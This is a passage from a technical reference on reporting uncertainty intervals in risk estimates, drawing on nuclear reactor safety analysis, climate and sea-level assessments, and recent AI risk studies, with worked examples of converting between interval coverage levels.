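The NRC later adopted a simpler rule for its own decisions. Its 1986 safety goal policy sets objectives for public health, but regulators mostly use more convenient stand-ins, such as the core damage frequency and the frequency of a large, early release of radioactive material. Regulatory Guide 1.174 contains numerical guidelines for both, which the NRC applies when a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence. Siu and colleagues report that, under the guide, the initial comparison with these guidelines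 should use mean values because of how the NRC developed the guidelines. A limit designed for means would be too lenient if applied to medians. Anyone who sets a risk threshold for AI would also have to choose which statistic to compare with it.

The two approaches can give different results. In this reference's running example, the core damage frequency has a median of 1 in 10,000 a year and an error factor of 10, which makes the mean 2.7 in 10,000. If the limit is 2 in 10,000, the plant fails on the mean, even though there is a 69% probability that its true frequency is below the limit. The mean is stricter here because it depends on how far above the limit the frequency might be, as well as how likely it is to be above.

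Siu and colleagues admit that the mean "has no everyday intuitive meaning", but defend it on practical grounds. It is one number that anyone can compare with a criterion, it is easy to calculate, and every part of the distribution affects it. They add that it is the right measure under certain conditions in formal theories of decision-making.

Means can also be added, which medians and other percentiles generally can't. Siu and colleagues estimate that the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States is about 5 in 1,000 a year, by summing the mean frequencies for all operating plants. For 100 plants like the one in the running example, the expected number of accidents is 2.7 in 100 years. Adding the medians instead would give 1 accident in 100 years, which leaves out more than 60% of the expected number.

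While the NRC's staff were writing the guide, they discussed using two criteria together, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but decided on the mean alone. If a distribution is lognormal, a limit on the mean also limits the 90th percentile. The 90th percentile divided by the mean is exp(1.28*σ* − *σ*²/2), which is never more than 2.3, however large *σ* is. A plant whose mean is below the limit therefore has a 90th percentile of at most 2.3 times the limit. (For the 95th percentile the maximum is 3.9 times.) A separate limit on the 90th percentile would have changed decisions only if it had been less than 2.3 times the limit on the mean. These maximums don't apply to other distributions.

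The guide treats the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable results as blurred, so the mean does not automatically decide whether a result is acceptable. Siu and colleagues stress that the numerical results should not be the only basis for a decision. The guide also considers how much a proposed change would raise the core damage frequency, and treats an increase of 1 in a million a year as small. This increase is less uncertain than the frequency itself, because analysts calculate the frequencies before and after the change with the same model and many of its errors cancel out.

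The interval has a supporting role. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) ask analysts at this stage to describe the uncertainty in each input, carry it through to the result, and only then compare the result with the guideline. Analysts therefore need the distribution even when the decision uses only the mean. An analyst who puts average inputs into the model will usually underestimate the mean if components share data, as the diesel generators do. If the outcome is unsatisfactory, the plant's owner can refine the analysis, ask for a different change, or offer extra safeguards or monitoring.

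In practice, many plants do not report an interval. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors, mostly from requests for licence changes, and found that the supporting analyses typically did not quantify the uncertainty. The American standard for reactor PRAs requires analysts to describe uncertainty but not to calculate it. The 61 estimates run from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year. That range shows how much plants differ, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about one plant.

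### When the mean lies outside the interval

For a moderately uncertain lognormal quantity, the mean lies above the median but well inside the central 90% interval. As the uncertainty grows, the mean eventually rises above the interval's upper end.

The upper end of any central interval is the median times exp(*zσ*), where *z* depends on the coverage level and is 1.645 for 90%. The mean is the median times exp(*σ*²/2). It is therefore above the upper end when *σ*²/2 is greater than *zσ*, which is the same as *σ* being greater than 2*z*. Since the error factor is exp(1.645*σ*), the crossing point for each interval is at an error factor of exp(3.29*z*):

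| Central interval | Upper end | *σ* at the crossing point | Error factor at the crossing point | Mean divided by median there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75th percentile | 1.35 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 66% | 83rd percentile | 1.91 | 23 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 90th percentile | 2.56 | 68 | 27 |
| 90% | 95th percentile | 3.29 | 224 | 224 |

The running example is just past the first of these points. Its error factor is 10, its mean is 0.000266 a year, and its 75th percentile is 0.000257 a year. If the assessors printed a central 50% interval, the mean would lie slightly above the interval's upper end, and a reader who saw both might suspect a misprint.

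In NUREG-1150's whole-plant results, the mean is well below the 95th percentile. With error factors of 3 to 10, the mean of a lognormal distribution lies between about the 64th and 76th percentiles. Ranges for single accident sequences can be wider, spanning several factors of ten. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution are a factor of 1,000 apart, the mean is at the 85th percentile, above a central 66% interval. If they are a factor of 10,000 apart, it is at the 92nd, above a central 80% interval. A 90% interval contains the mean in both cases, which is a modest advantage of the nuclear convention over narrower ones.

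A reader who knows the percentiles and that the distribution is lognormal can calculate the mean. But simulation results may not follow any standard curve, and then the percentiles don't determine the mean. In the running example, frequencies above the 95th percentile average about 2 in 1,000 a year. Suppose a colleague agrees with the assessors about everything up to the 95th percentile but thinks the top 5% averages 1 in 100. Both would report the same 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile, but the colleague's mean would be 6.6 in 10,000, about two and a half times the assessors' mean. Readers would see this difference only if both also reported the mean.

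### What the percentiles leave out

Drouin and colleagues divide the analysts' lack of knowledge into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the model, such as a pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent something, such as how a fire spreads through a control room. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model omits, either deliberately or because the analysts never thought of it.

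Siu and colleagues point out that published intervals typically cover only parameter uncertainty. Monte Carlo simulation handles this kind easily because each parameter already has a distribution. For model uncertainty, analysts usually change an assumption and see how much the result changes. They seldom quantify completeness uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues recommend screening each known omission to see whether it could matter, then monitoring the plant and correcting problems as they appear.

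The 90% is the probability that the interval contains the true frequency, assuming the model is right and nothing important is missing. The IPCC faced a similar problem with its climate projections and assigned less than 90% probability to their 5th-to-95th-percentile range. Reactor analysts instead keep the 90% label and discuss their other doubts separately, so readers who look only at the interval will think the analysts are more certain than they are.

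Estimates of earthquake risk can depend heavily on the choice of model. Analysts make them using hazard curves, which give the frequency of ground shaking at each strength. NUREG-1150 used two sets of curves, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other from the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research body. At Surry, the mean core damage frequency from earthquakes was 1.16 in 10,000 a year with the Livermore curves and 0.25 in 10,000 with the institute's. The NRC printed a separate bar for each. If it had instead given the two equal weight and reported a single mean of about 0.7 in 10,000 with a wider interval, readers would not have known that one disputed input changed the estimate by more than a factor of four.

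At the NRC's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012), experts listed 133 uncertainty issues in four areas of reactor PRA. Model uncertainty predominated for earthquakes and for the release of radioactive material after core damage, while fires and reactor shutdowns had a more even mix of types. The count doesn't measure how much the issues affect the result, but it suggests that an interval based only on parameter uncertainty leaves out much of what worries specialists, particularly in the later stages of an accident.

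Analysts can include model uncertainty in the interval if they have some evidence of how wrong the model tends to be. Siu and colleagues mention early fire studies in which the analysts multiplied their fire model's output by an uncertain factor and used the few available experiments to decide how wide that factor's distribution should be. More recent studies have not used this approach. It seems sensible where experiments exist, but analysts can't run experiments on accidents they haven't thought of.

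Omissions matter most when the estimated frequency is very low. Suppose an analysis overlooks accidents that happen once in 100,000 years. If the original estimate was once in 10,000 years, including them raises it by only 10%. If it was once in a million years, like Grand Gulf's median, the corrected frequency is 11 times the original, which is above the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution with that median and an error factor of 10.

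This is presumably why the NRC added a note to its charts in *Perspectives and Uses*. The note advised readers to view core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 a year "with caution", because the analysis might not have considered every kind of event. Siu and colleagues report estimates for new reactor designs from about 1 in 25 million to 1 in 500,000 a year, all below that level.

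## How mixed widths make estimates incomparable

Reactor analysts report 90% intervals, and the IPCC reports both 66% and 90% ranges. AI developers could use either width or another one. If they use different widths, readers who compare their ranges can draw the wrong conclusion, even when every range is correct and clearly labelled.

### One belief at five widths

The running example is a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.0001 a year and an error factor of 10. These are its central intervals at five coverage levels:

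| Coverage level | Percentiles at the ends | Range (frequency per year) | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25th and 75th | 0.000039 to 0.00026 | 7 |
| 66% | 17th and 83rd | 0.000026 to 0.00038 | 14 |
| 80% | 10th and 90th | 0.000017 to 0.0006 | 36 |
| 90% | 5th and 95th | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 100 |
| 95% | 2.5th and 97.5th | 0.0000064 to 0.0016 | 240 |

All five rows describe the same belief. But a reader who saw the first row in one study and the last in another would probably think the first team knew far more about the risk and the second team was more worried about it.

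The choice of width matters most when assessors know least. In the running example, the upper end of the 95% interval is six times that of the 50% interval. With an error factor of 3 it would be only 2.4 times as high, and with an error factor of 30, 14 times. Two groups of engineers estimating how often a common pump fails could use different widths without causing much confusion, but estimates of rare catastrophes are usually far more uncertain.

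A change of width can also look like a reduction in risk. If the assessors reported a 90% interval one year and a 66% interval the next, the upper end would fall from 0.001 to 0.00038, even if they had learned nothing new and made nothing safer. A plot of the upper ends over time would show a drop of more than 60%.

### Two developers and one limit

Suppose two AI developers estimate the yearly frequency of the same kind of catastrophe. Developer A reports a 66% interval of 0.00003 to 0.0003, and developer B reports a 90% interval of 0.000015 to 0.0007. If both distributions are lognormal, the two estimates are nearly the same, because A's 90% interval is about 0.000013 to 0.00069. But a reader comparing the reported intervals could conclude that B's system is more dangerous, because B's upper end is more than twice A's.

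Suppose a regulator requires the upper end of the printed range to be below 0.0005. A passes and B fails, even though the chance that the true frequency is above 0.0005 is 8.4% under A's distribution and 8.7% under B's. The regulator has treated two almost identical risks differently because the developers chose different interval widths.

Specifying either width would remove the inconsistency. Both developers fail at 90%, and both pass at 66%, where B's interval ends at 0.00031. The regulator would still have to decide whether to tolerate the 17% chance of exceeding the limit that central 66% intervals allow, or only the 5% chance that central 90% intervals allow. Without a specified width, each developer makes that decision for itself.

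Under the rule, a developer can also pass with a clearly higher risk than one that fails. Developer C has a median of 0.0001 and an error factor of 15, so its 95th percentile is 0.0015, more than twice B's. C passes because it prints a 50% interval, which runs from 0.000033 to 0.0003. The chance that C's true frequency is above the limit is 16%, nearly double the chance for B, which failed. C's printed range is also almost the same as A's, so similar ranges are no more reliable a guide to risk than different ones.

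Combining published ranges causes another problem. Suppose a reviewer takes the geometric average (the square root of the product) of A's and B's lower ends, and does the same with their upper ends. The result is 0.000021 to 0.00046. A and B have almost the same distribution, and this range covers about 80% of it, a width neither developer used. The reviewer could not label the range correctly without first converting A's and B's ranges.

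### Converting one width to another

The conversion needs the range, its coverage level and an assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a central interval from *L* to *U* and a lognormal distribution, the median and the log standard deviation are

*m* = √(*L* × *U*) and *σ* = ln(*U*/*L*) / (2*z*),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve to the end of an interval with that coverage. The ends at a new coverage level are *m*·exp(±*z*′*σ*), where *z*′ is the value for the new level.

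For developer A, *m* is about 0.000095, and the upper end of the 66% interval is 3.16 times that. The interval's half-width on a natural-log scale is therefore ln(3.16), or 1.15. Widening the interval from 66% to 90% multiplies the half-width by 1.645/0.954, or 1.72, which gives 1.98. Since exp(1.98) is about 7.3, the 90% interval runs from *m*/7.3 to 7.3*m*.

The last column of this table shows what A's 95th percentile would be if its printed range had each of the five coverage levels:

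| Coverage of the printed range | *z* | Multiply the log half-width by this to reach 90% | 95th percentile implied by 0.00003 to 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 2.44 | 0.0016 |
| 66% | 0.954 | 1.72 | 0.00069 |
| 80% | 1.282 | 1.28 | 0.00042 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 0.84 | 0.00025 |

If A had left out the coverage level, a reader could put its 95th percentile anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.0016, and could not tell whether that percentile was below the regulator's limit.

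For quantities with a roughly normal distribution, the same multipliers apply to the ordinary half-width, the distance from the middle of the interval to either end. Probabilities of one-off events need a third scale, the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose a developer gives a 66% interval of 5% to 60% for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The lognormal formula would put the upper end of the 90% interval at 147%, which is impossible. The log-odds scale gives a 90% interval of about 1.5% to 83%.

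The IPCC's Sixth Assessment gave climate sensitivity at two widths, so its figures can be used to test a conversion between them. The likely range was 2.5 to 4°C. If that range had exactly 66% coverage and the distribution were lognormal, the 90% interval would be 2.1 to 4.7°C. The IPCC's very likely range was 2 to 5°C. The converted interval is close at the lower end but 0.3°C short at the upper end, which matters more for risk. Rounding may explain part of the gap.

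### Where the conversion fails

A 66% interval contains no information about the shape of the tails outside it, so the conversion has to assume one. Student's t distribution has a bell shape like the normal distribution but heavier tails, especially when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small. Suppose the logarithm of the frequency follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and its 66% interval is the same as in the running example. The 95th percentile is then about 0.0016 a year instead of 0.001. The 99th percentile is about 0.021 instead of 0.0026, a difference of a factor of eight. (This distribution has no finite mean, so assessors who used it would also have to set some maximum frequency before they could report one.)

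Lighter tails cause the opposite error. If the logarithm is uniformly distributed between two hard limits, the same 66% interval implies a 95th percentile of only 0.00062. All three shapes fit the printed range, but their 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 2.6.

Converting from a wide interval to a narrow one is safer. If the assessors had printed the 90% interval of 0.00001 to 0.001, the same three shapes would put the upper end of the 66% interval between 0.0003 and 0.00054, a range that spans a factor of 1.8. The assumed shape matters less because the result lies between two percentiles that the assessors judged.

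The conversion also assumes that the printed coverage is exact, but "likely" in the IPCC's sense means at least 66%. Suppose A used the word that way for its range of 0.00003 to 0.0003 and gave the range an 85% probability. Its 95th percentile would be about 0.00035, below the regulator's limit, but a reader who assumed exactly 66% would calculate 0.00069 instead.

The formula also fails for lopsided distributions. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the upper end to the median equals the ratio of the median to the lower end. If B had printed a median of 0.00005 with its range of 0.000015 to 0.0007, those ratios would be 14 and about 3.3. A reader could then see that the distribution wasn't lognormal, and could convert the two sides separately as an approximation. But readers can check this only if B prints its central figure and labels it as a median.

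### Linear rescaling in expert elicitation

Some researchers who ask experts for structured numerical judgements use a simpler conversion. Each expert gives a lower value, an upper value, a best estimate and the probability that the true value lies between the lower and upper values. Experts may choose different probabilities, so the researchers standardise the intervals by multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by the target probability divided by the stated one. To convert a 66% interval to a 90% interval, they multiply each distance by 90/66, or about 1.36.

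Linear rescaling is exact if the probability is spread evenly around the best estimate. For a normal distribution it stretches the interval too little, since the correct multiplier is 1.72. The error can be much larger for a skewed quantity such as an accident frequency. In the running example, the 66% interval is 0.000026 to 0.00038 around a median of 0.0001, and linear rescaling turns it into a nominal 90% interval from slightly below zero to 0.00048. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is less than half the true 95th percentile of 0.001. The frequency has a 13% chance of exceeding that upper end, while a reader would expect 5%.

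If the regulator used this method to convert A's interval, it would get an upper end of 0.00037. A would still pass and B would still fail, and the regulator would think it had made the two intervals comparable.

Applying the same rule to logarithms prevents negative frequencies and raises the running example's upper end to 0.00062, but that is still too low. The method also depends on what the expert means by a best estimate. The mode of the running example is at the 8th percentile, below the central 66% interval, so an expert who gave the mode as a best estimate would have to explain why it was outside the range.

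### Two kinds of 90%

Even if every assessor reported a 90% interval, two of these intervals could cover different kinds of uncertainty. The percentiles in a reactor study describe a computed distribution. Deng mentions a recommendation from the Electric Power Research Institute to use 25,000 Monte Carlo draws, which makes the 95th percentile the 23,750th lowest value. Deng's formula for the sampling error puts the true percentile between about the 23,693rd and 23,807th values, with 90% confidence. In the running example, that is an error of about 3% in the percentile's value in either direction.

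The small error shows only that the analysts calculated the model's 95th percentile accurately. The interval still doesn't reflect most of the uncertainty about the model itself.

An IPCC "very likely" range is a judgement that the true value has at least a 90% chance of lying inside it. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to consider all plausible sources of uncertainty. They warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from incomplete understanding or competing ideas of how a system works, and say that authors who give a range, probability or distribution should estimate how much it matters. They also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, which may make their range too narrow, so they suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them.

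These instructions mean that the authors are trying to answer a broader question than the reactor analysts are, though they may still allow too little for structural error.

The difference can be large. Suppose a reactor analyst has computed a 90% interval of 0.00001 to 0.001 and then asks how wrong the model might be. The analyst decides that the true frequency could be the model's result multiplied by an unknown lognormal factor, with a median of 1 and an error factor of 5. If the two sources of error are independent, the squares of the logarithms of their error factors add, so the combined error factor is

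exp(√((ln 10)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 16.6.

Once the analyst allows for model error, the 90% interval is about 0.000006 to 0.0017. The original range, which the analyst would have labelled 90%, has only 82% coverage.

Suppose developer B's range of 0.000015 to 0.0007 already included an allowance for model error with an error factor of 3. Without that allowance, B would have reported a 90% interval of 0.000021 to 0.000496 and met the regulator's limit. A rule that fixed the coverage level at 90%, but not the kinds of uncertainty to include, would therefore reward developers for leaving out model error.

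### Mixed widths in climate research

Climate researchers have reported the same emissions data with different interval widths. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much carbon dioxide people emit and where it goes, and gives each estimate plus or minus one standard deviation. That range has 68% coverage if the errors are normally distributed and unbiased. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) takes its carbon dioxide emissions from the same budget but gives 90% intervals. The figures below are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the third column shows the one-standard-deviation ranges multiplied by 1.645.

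| | Friedlingstein and colleagues, 68% | Converted to 90% | Forster, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use emissions, average for 2015–2024 | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 5.0 ± 4.3 | 5 ± 3.5 |
| Fossil emissions, 2024 | 37.8 ± 1.8 | 37.8 ± 3.0 | 38.6 ± 3.1 |

For fossil emissions, the conversion explains nearly all the difference in width. The central figures differ because Friedlingstein and colleagues subtract the carbon dioxide that cement absorbs, about 0.8 billion tonnes.

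The land-use figures are more misleading. Forster's range is narrower than Friedlingstein's at equal coverage, even though it looks wider and therefore more cautious. This is because the two reports also calculate uncertainty differently. Forster follows the IPCC's Sixth Assessment and applies a fixed uncertainty of 70% to land-use emissions. Friedlingstein and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, for both the ten-year average and 2024 alone. A reader who knew both widths and converted them correctly would still get two different 90% intervals for the same quantity.

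Friedlingstein and colleagues chose the narrower width because they find it hard to characterise the uncertainty in how much carbon moves between the air, land and ocean, particularly for single years. They think 68% reflects how well they can currently quantify it. This choice reasonably avoids claiming knowledge of the tails, but readers who need a 90% interval will probably multiply the half-width by 1.645, which assumes normal tails that the researchers did not claim.

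In the same budget, Friedlingstein and colleagues also print the full range from lowest to highest where fewer than ten individual estimates are available. The coverage of such a range depends on the number of estimates. If the estimates and the true value were independent draws from one distribution, the range of *n* estimates would contain the true value with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 50% for three estimates and 80% for nine. Coverage would usually be lower for estimates that share data or methods.

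Sea-level researchers have mixed interval widths for longer. In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018) collected projections from 74 studies published since 1983. They wanted the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles from each study, but some gave the 10th, 50th and 90th, some gave a mean with one standard deviation on either side, and others gave a single number. If a projection is normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 metres and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, its "upper estimate" could be 1.10 metres (one standard deviation above the mean), 1.18 metres (the 90th percentile) or 1.29 metres (the 95th percentile).

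The studies' projections covered different periods, so Garner and colleagues converted each rise to a rate per 100 years. They had no equally simple way to standardise the percentiles, so they recorded beside the numbers how each study defined its lower, central and upper estimates. Anyone who reuses the database can at least see which figures are not comparable.

The IPCC's ranges for sea-level rise are also hard to compare across its own reports. Its first three assessments gave the extremes across several emissions scenarios. These ranges mix scientific uncertainty with different assumptions about future emissions, so they have no coverage level. The Fourth Assessment (2007) used 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges across scenarios and gave an overall range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres. The Fifth (2013) used likely ranges and gave 0.26 to 0.82 metres. The upper end rose mainly because the Fifth Assessment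 included faster changes in the ice sheets, but the claimed coverage also fell, which a reader comparing only the two ranges would miss.

Garner and colleagues found that most upper estimates of sea-level rise under high emissions in individual studies were above the IPCC's. They suggest several possible reasons, including the IPCC's narrower percentile bounds, models that respond too weakly to changes in the ice sheets, and the caution of large groups that have to agree. Width can account for only a small part of the largest gaps. For the highest-emission scenario, the Fifth Assessment's likely range for 2100 was 0.52 to 0.98 metres. If that range had exactly 66% coverage, the 90% interval would end at about 1.15 metres for a normal distribution and 1.23 metres for a lognormal one, though this conversion assumes a tail that the IPCC had declined to estimate. The highest upper estimate in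 the studies published since 2013 was 2.54 metres.

The Fifth Assessment's figure of 0.82 metres also illustrates the two kinds of 90%. It is the 95th percentile of a model spread that the IPCC called only "likely". Someone adding it to a database could record it as a 95th percentile, based on the models, or as roughly an 83rd percentile, based on the IPCC's judgement. The upper end of a 90% interval would be 0.82 metres on the first reading and about 1 metre on the second.

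## The ranges AI risk studies and developers report now

AI risk studies report ranges at several coverage levels, and SaferAI mixes levels within a single project. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published the project's methodology paper, which explains how to estimate AI risk by simulation. A companion paper from the same month, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk.

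The table includes three other sources. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. Hong and colleagues ran a trial in 2026 of how much AI models help people with biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2023) asked forecasters about threats to humanity, and the table gives its figure as cited by Saeri and colleagues.

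| Source | Quantity | Central figure | Coverage level | Is the level stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, baseline inputs | Chance that one step of an attack succeeds | Mode | 90% | Yes, in column headings |
| SaferAI, human experts | The same, and numbers such as attacks per year | Best guess | 50% to 100% | Yes, each expert chooses it |
| SaferAI, AI-generated estimates | The same | "Final probability" | 90% requested | Ambiguous |
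| SaferAI, results | Expected yearly harm, as a multiple of the baseline | Mean | 50% | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Mean of the panel | 95% | Yes |
| METR | Time horizon of a model | Estimate from test results | 95% | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Effect of AI help in biology | Estimate from trial results | 95% | Yes |
| Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% | No range | – |

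Most of these ranges are labeled, so a reader could convert them to a common width. They still would not be comparable, because some describe measurement error and others describe uncertainty about a risk.

Saeri and colleagues also mention tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. That range has no coverage level because its ends are different estimates. The tournament also set a higher threshold for catastrophe, 800 million deaths compared with the 1 million Saeri and colleagues used.

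### Error in a measurement and uncertainty about a risk

In a "50% time horizon" with a 95% interval, the 50% is the model's success rate on tasks of that length, and the 95% is the coverage level of the range around the measured length. Someone who knew a model's time horizon exactly would still have to judge how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the time horizon among the metrics in use and adds that estimates are meaningful only if the metric captures a relevant aspect of risk. The interval in the biology trial has the same limitation, because adding participants would narrow it without showing how many people want to misuse biology.

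The expert survey looks closer to a direct estimate of risk. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and assuming no new efforts to reduce the risk, experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

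Saeri and colleagues calculated this interval by bootstrapping. In the usual version, a computer draws a new panel at random from the real one, allowing the same expert to appear more than once, and calculates the new panel's average. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the averages.

The interval measures how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts. Individual experts disagreed far more than its width suggests. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and with panels of that size, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 percentage points between individual answers. Some experts must therefore have given figures above the interval's upper end of 26.4%, so a regulator should not treat that figure as a cautious estimate of the risk. A panel ten times as large, with the same spread of opinion, would have an interval of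 about 20% to 23%, even if its members knew no more about dangerous capabilities.

Enlarging the panel also would not correct any errors its members share. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also saw each other's ratings and reasons between the three rounds. If this made their answers more similar, it narrowed the interval without adding evidence about the risks.

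The survey's main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Sampling error alone makes that count uncertain. False information, one of the five risks with the highest expected severity, had an average of 12.8% and an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%. When experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, at 11% or 12%. If the intervals for those five are about as wide as the intervals for the other risks, they all include 10%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it.

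### What goes into SaferAI's model

SaferAI estimates expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. It calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances for the separate steps of an attack. The researchers first estimate all four factors for attackers who get no significant help from AI. Human experts or AI models then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the system can solve on a standard test.

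The baseline estimates consist of three numbers, in columns headed "5% confidence", "Mode" and "95% confidence". The range is labelled a credible interval in the notes beside them, so the outer numbers are presumably the 5th and 95th percentiles.

A cybersecurity expert who reviewed one scenario described the columns differently. Murray and colleagues had altered three of the scenario's twelve probabilities to see whether he would object. They warned him that some values might be false, and he questioned all three altered ones. In one comment he called the columns "5th/mode/90th" and suggested changing the values to 40%, 60% and 80%. The "90th" may have been a slip, but it leaves the meaning of his 80% unclear. If he meant a 90th percentile, the 95th would be about 86% on a roughly normal curve.

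The test is mildly reassuring about central values, but it can't show whether a reviewer would notice a range with the wrong coverage level, because the altered modes differed from the originals by 20 to 65 percentage points.

For the simulation, SaferAI turns each probability estimate into a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0% and 100%. A beta distribution has only two adjustable parameters, α and β, so it usually can't match three numbers exactly. One of the baseline estimates is 20%, 50% and 90%. If both parameters are above 1, the mode of a beta distribution is

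(α − 1)/(α + β − 2),

which equals 50% only when α and β are equal. The curve is then symmetrical, but 20% and 90% are not equally far from 50%. A fitted curve can match any two of the three numbers:

| Numbers matched | 5th percentile | Mode | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and lower end | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Mode and upper end | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Both ends | 20% | 63% | 90% | 57% |

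In the first row, the chance of a value above 90% is only 0.6%, although the original estimate implied 5%. SaferAI fits its curves numerically, which presumably gives a compromise between these options. If so, the reported endpoints are only approximately the 5th and 95th percentiles of the fitted distribution.

For quantities without a natural ceiling, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, a beta curve stretched between a minimum and a maximum. The fitting procedure chooses both limits, and the curve gives no probability to values outside them. A PERT curve with a minimum of zero, fitted to the mode and 95th percentile of this reference's running example, would stop at about 0.0022 a year, whereas the lognormal distribution gives a 1.4% chance of a higher frequency.

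### Experts and AI models as estimators

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios. For each factor, at each of five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a range, a best guess and their confidence in the range, as in the format described earlier. They could choose any confidence from 50% to 100%, which was intended to reduce overconfidence. Each expert had to make about 50 such estimates in each of two rounds.

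Different confidence levels cause little trouble in the calculation, because the fitted curve can account for them, but they would mislead anyone who compared the raw ranges without converting them. The format also doesn't specify how the remaining probability is split above and below the range. And if an expert reports 100% confidence in a range narrower than 0% to 100%, a beta distribution can't reproduce that answer, because it always puts some probability outside such a range.

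For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. The published prompt tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past and asks it to use 90% for any credible interval. The answer form then asks for a minimum probability, a maximum probability and the model's "confidence in range". If the model enters 0.8, the range could be an 80% interval, or it could be an intended 90% interval to which the model then assigned only 80% confidence. Removing either the confidence question or the request for 90% would resolve the ambiguity.

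SaferAI also ran the AI model on the experts' scenario to compare its estimates with theirs. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower and varied less from one simulated specialist to another. In the other eight scenarios, the error bars come from the AI model alone, so narrow bars could mean that the answer is fairly certain, or only that five versions of one model give similar estimates.

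### What comes out

SaferAI's main charts show the expected yearly harm with AI divided by the expected yearly harm without it. The error bars are 50% intervals, running from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The captions make this clear, but a reader who compared these bars with the 90% ranges in the baseline tables could mistake their lower coverage for lower uncertainty.

The bars also leave out uncertainty about the baseline, because Murray and colleagues divide the uncertain harm with AI by a single number, the baseline mean. An interval for the ratio that included this uncertainty might be wider or narrower. It would be narrower if the same uncertain quantities, such as the number of attackers, raise or lower the baseline and the harm with AI together. Reactor analysts rely on this effect when they compare a plant's core damage frequency before and after a change.

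In the scenario that human experts assessed, the mean was above the upper end of the error bar. As the section on nuclear risk showed, the mean of a lognormal quantity lies above its 50% interval when the error factor exceeds about 9.

But SaferAI's distribution is a mixture of nine people's beliefs, so disagreement among them can have the same effect. Suppose eight experts are sure that AI doubles the harm, and the ninth is sure it multiplies it by 20. The mean is 4, but the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 2. The chart would look the same if all nine experts shared a suitably skewed distribution. Readers would need to see each expert's distribution to tell these cases apart.

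The width of the input ranges can change whether AI appears to raise or lower risk. In two of the nine scenarios, the expected harm was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the AI model's estimates assumed that current tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, and because its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Narrowing a skewed distribution lowers its mean, so part of the apparent reduction in risk may come from the AI model's narrower ranges.

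All these ranges are for expected harm, which is an average over many imagined years. Suppose an attack costs $100 billion and happens on average once a century. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, and an assessor might reasonably give it a 50% interval of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. The harm in any actual year would be either nothing or $100 billion, both of which are outside the interval.

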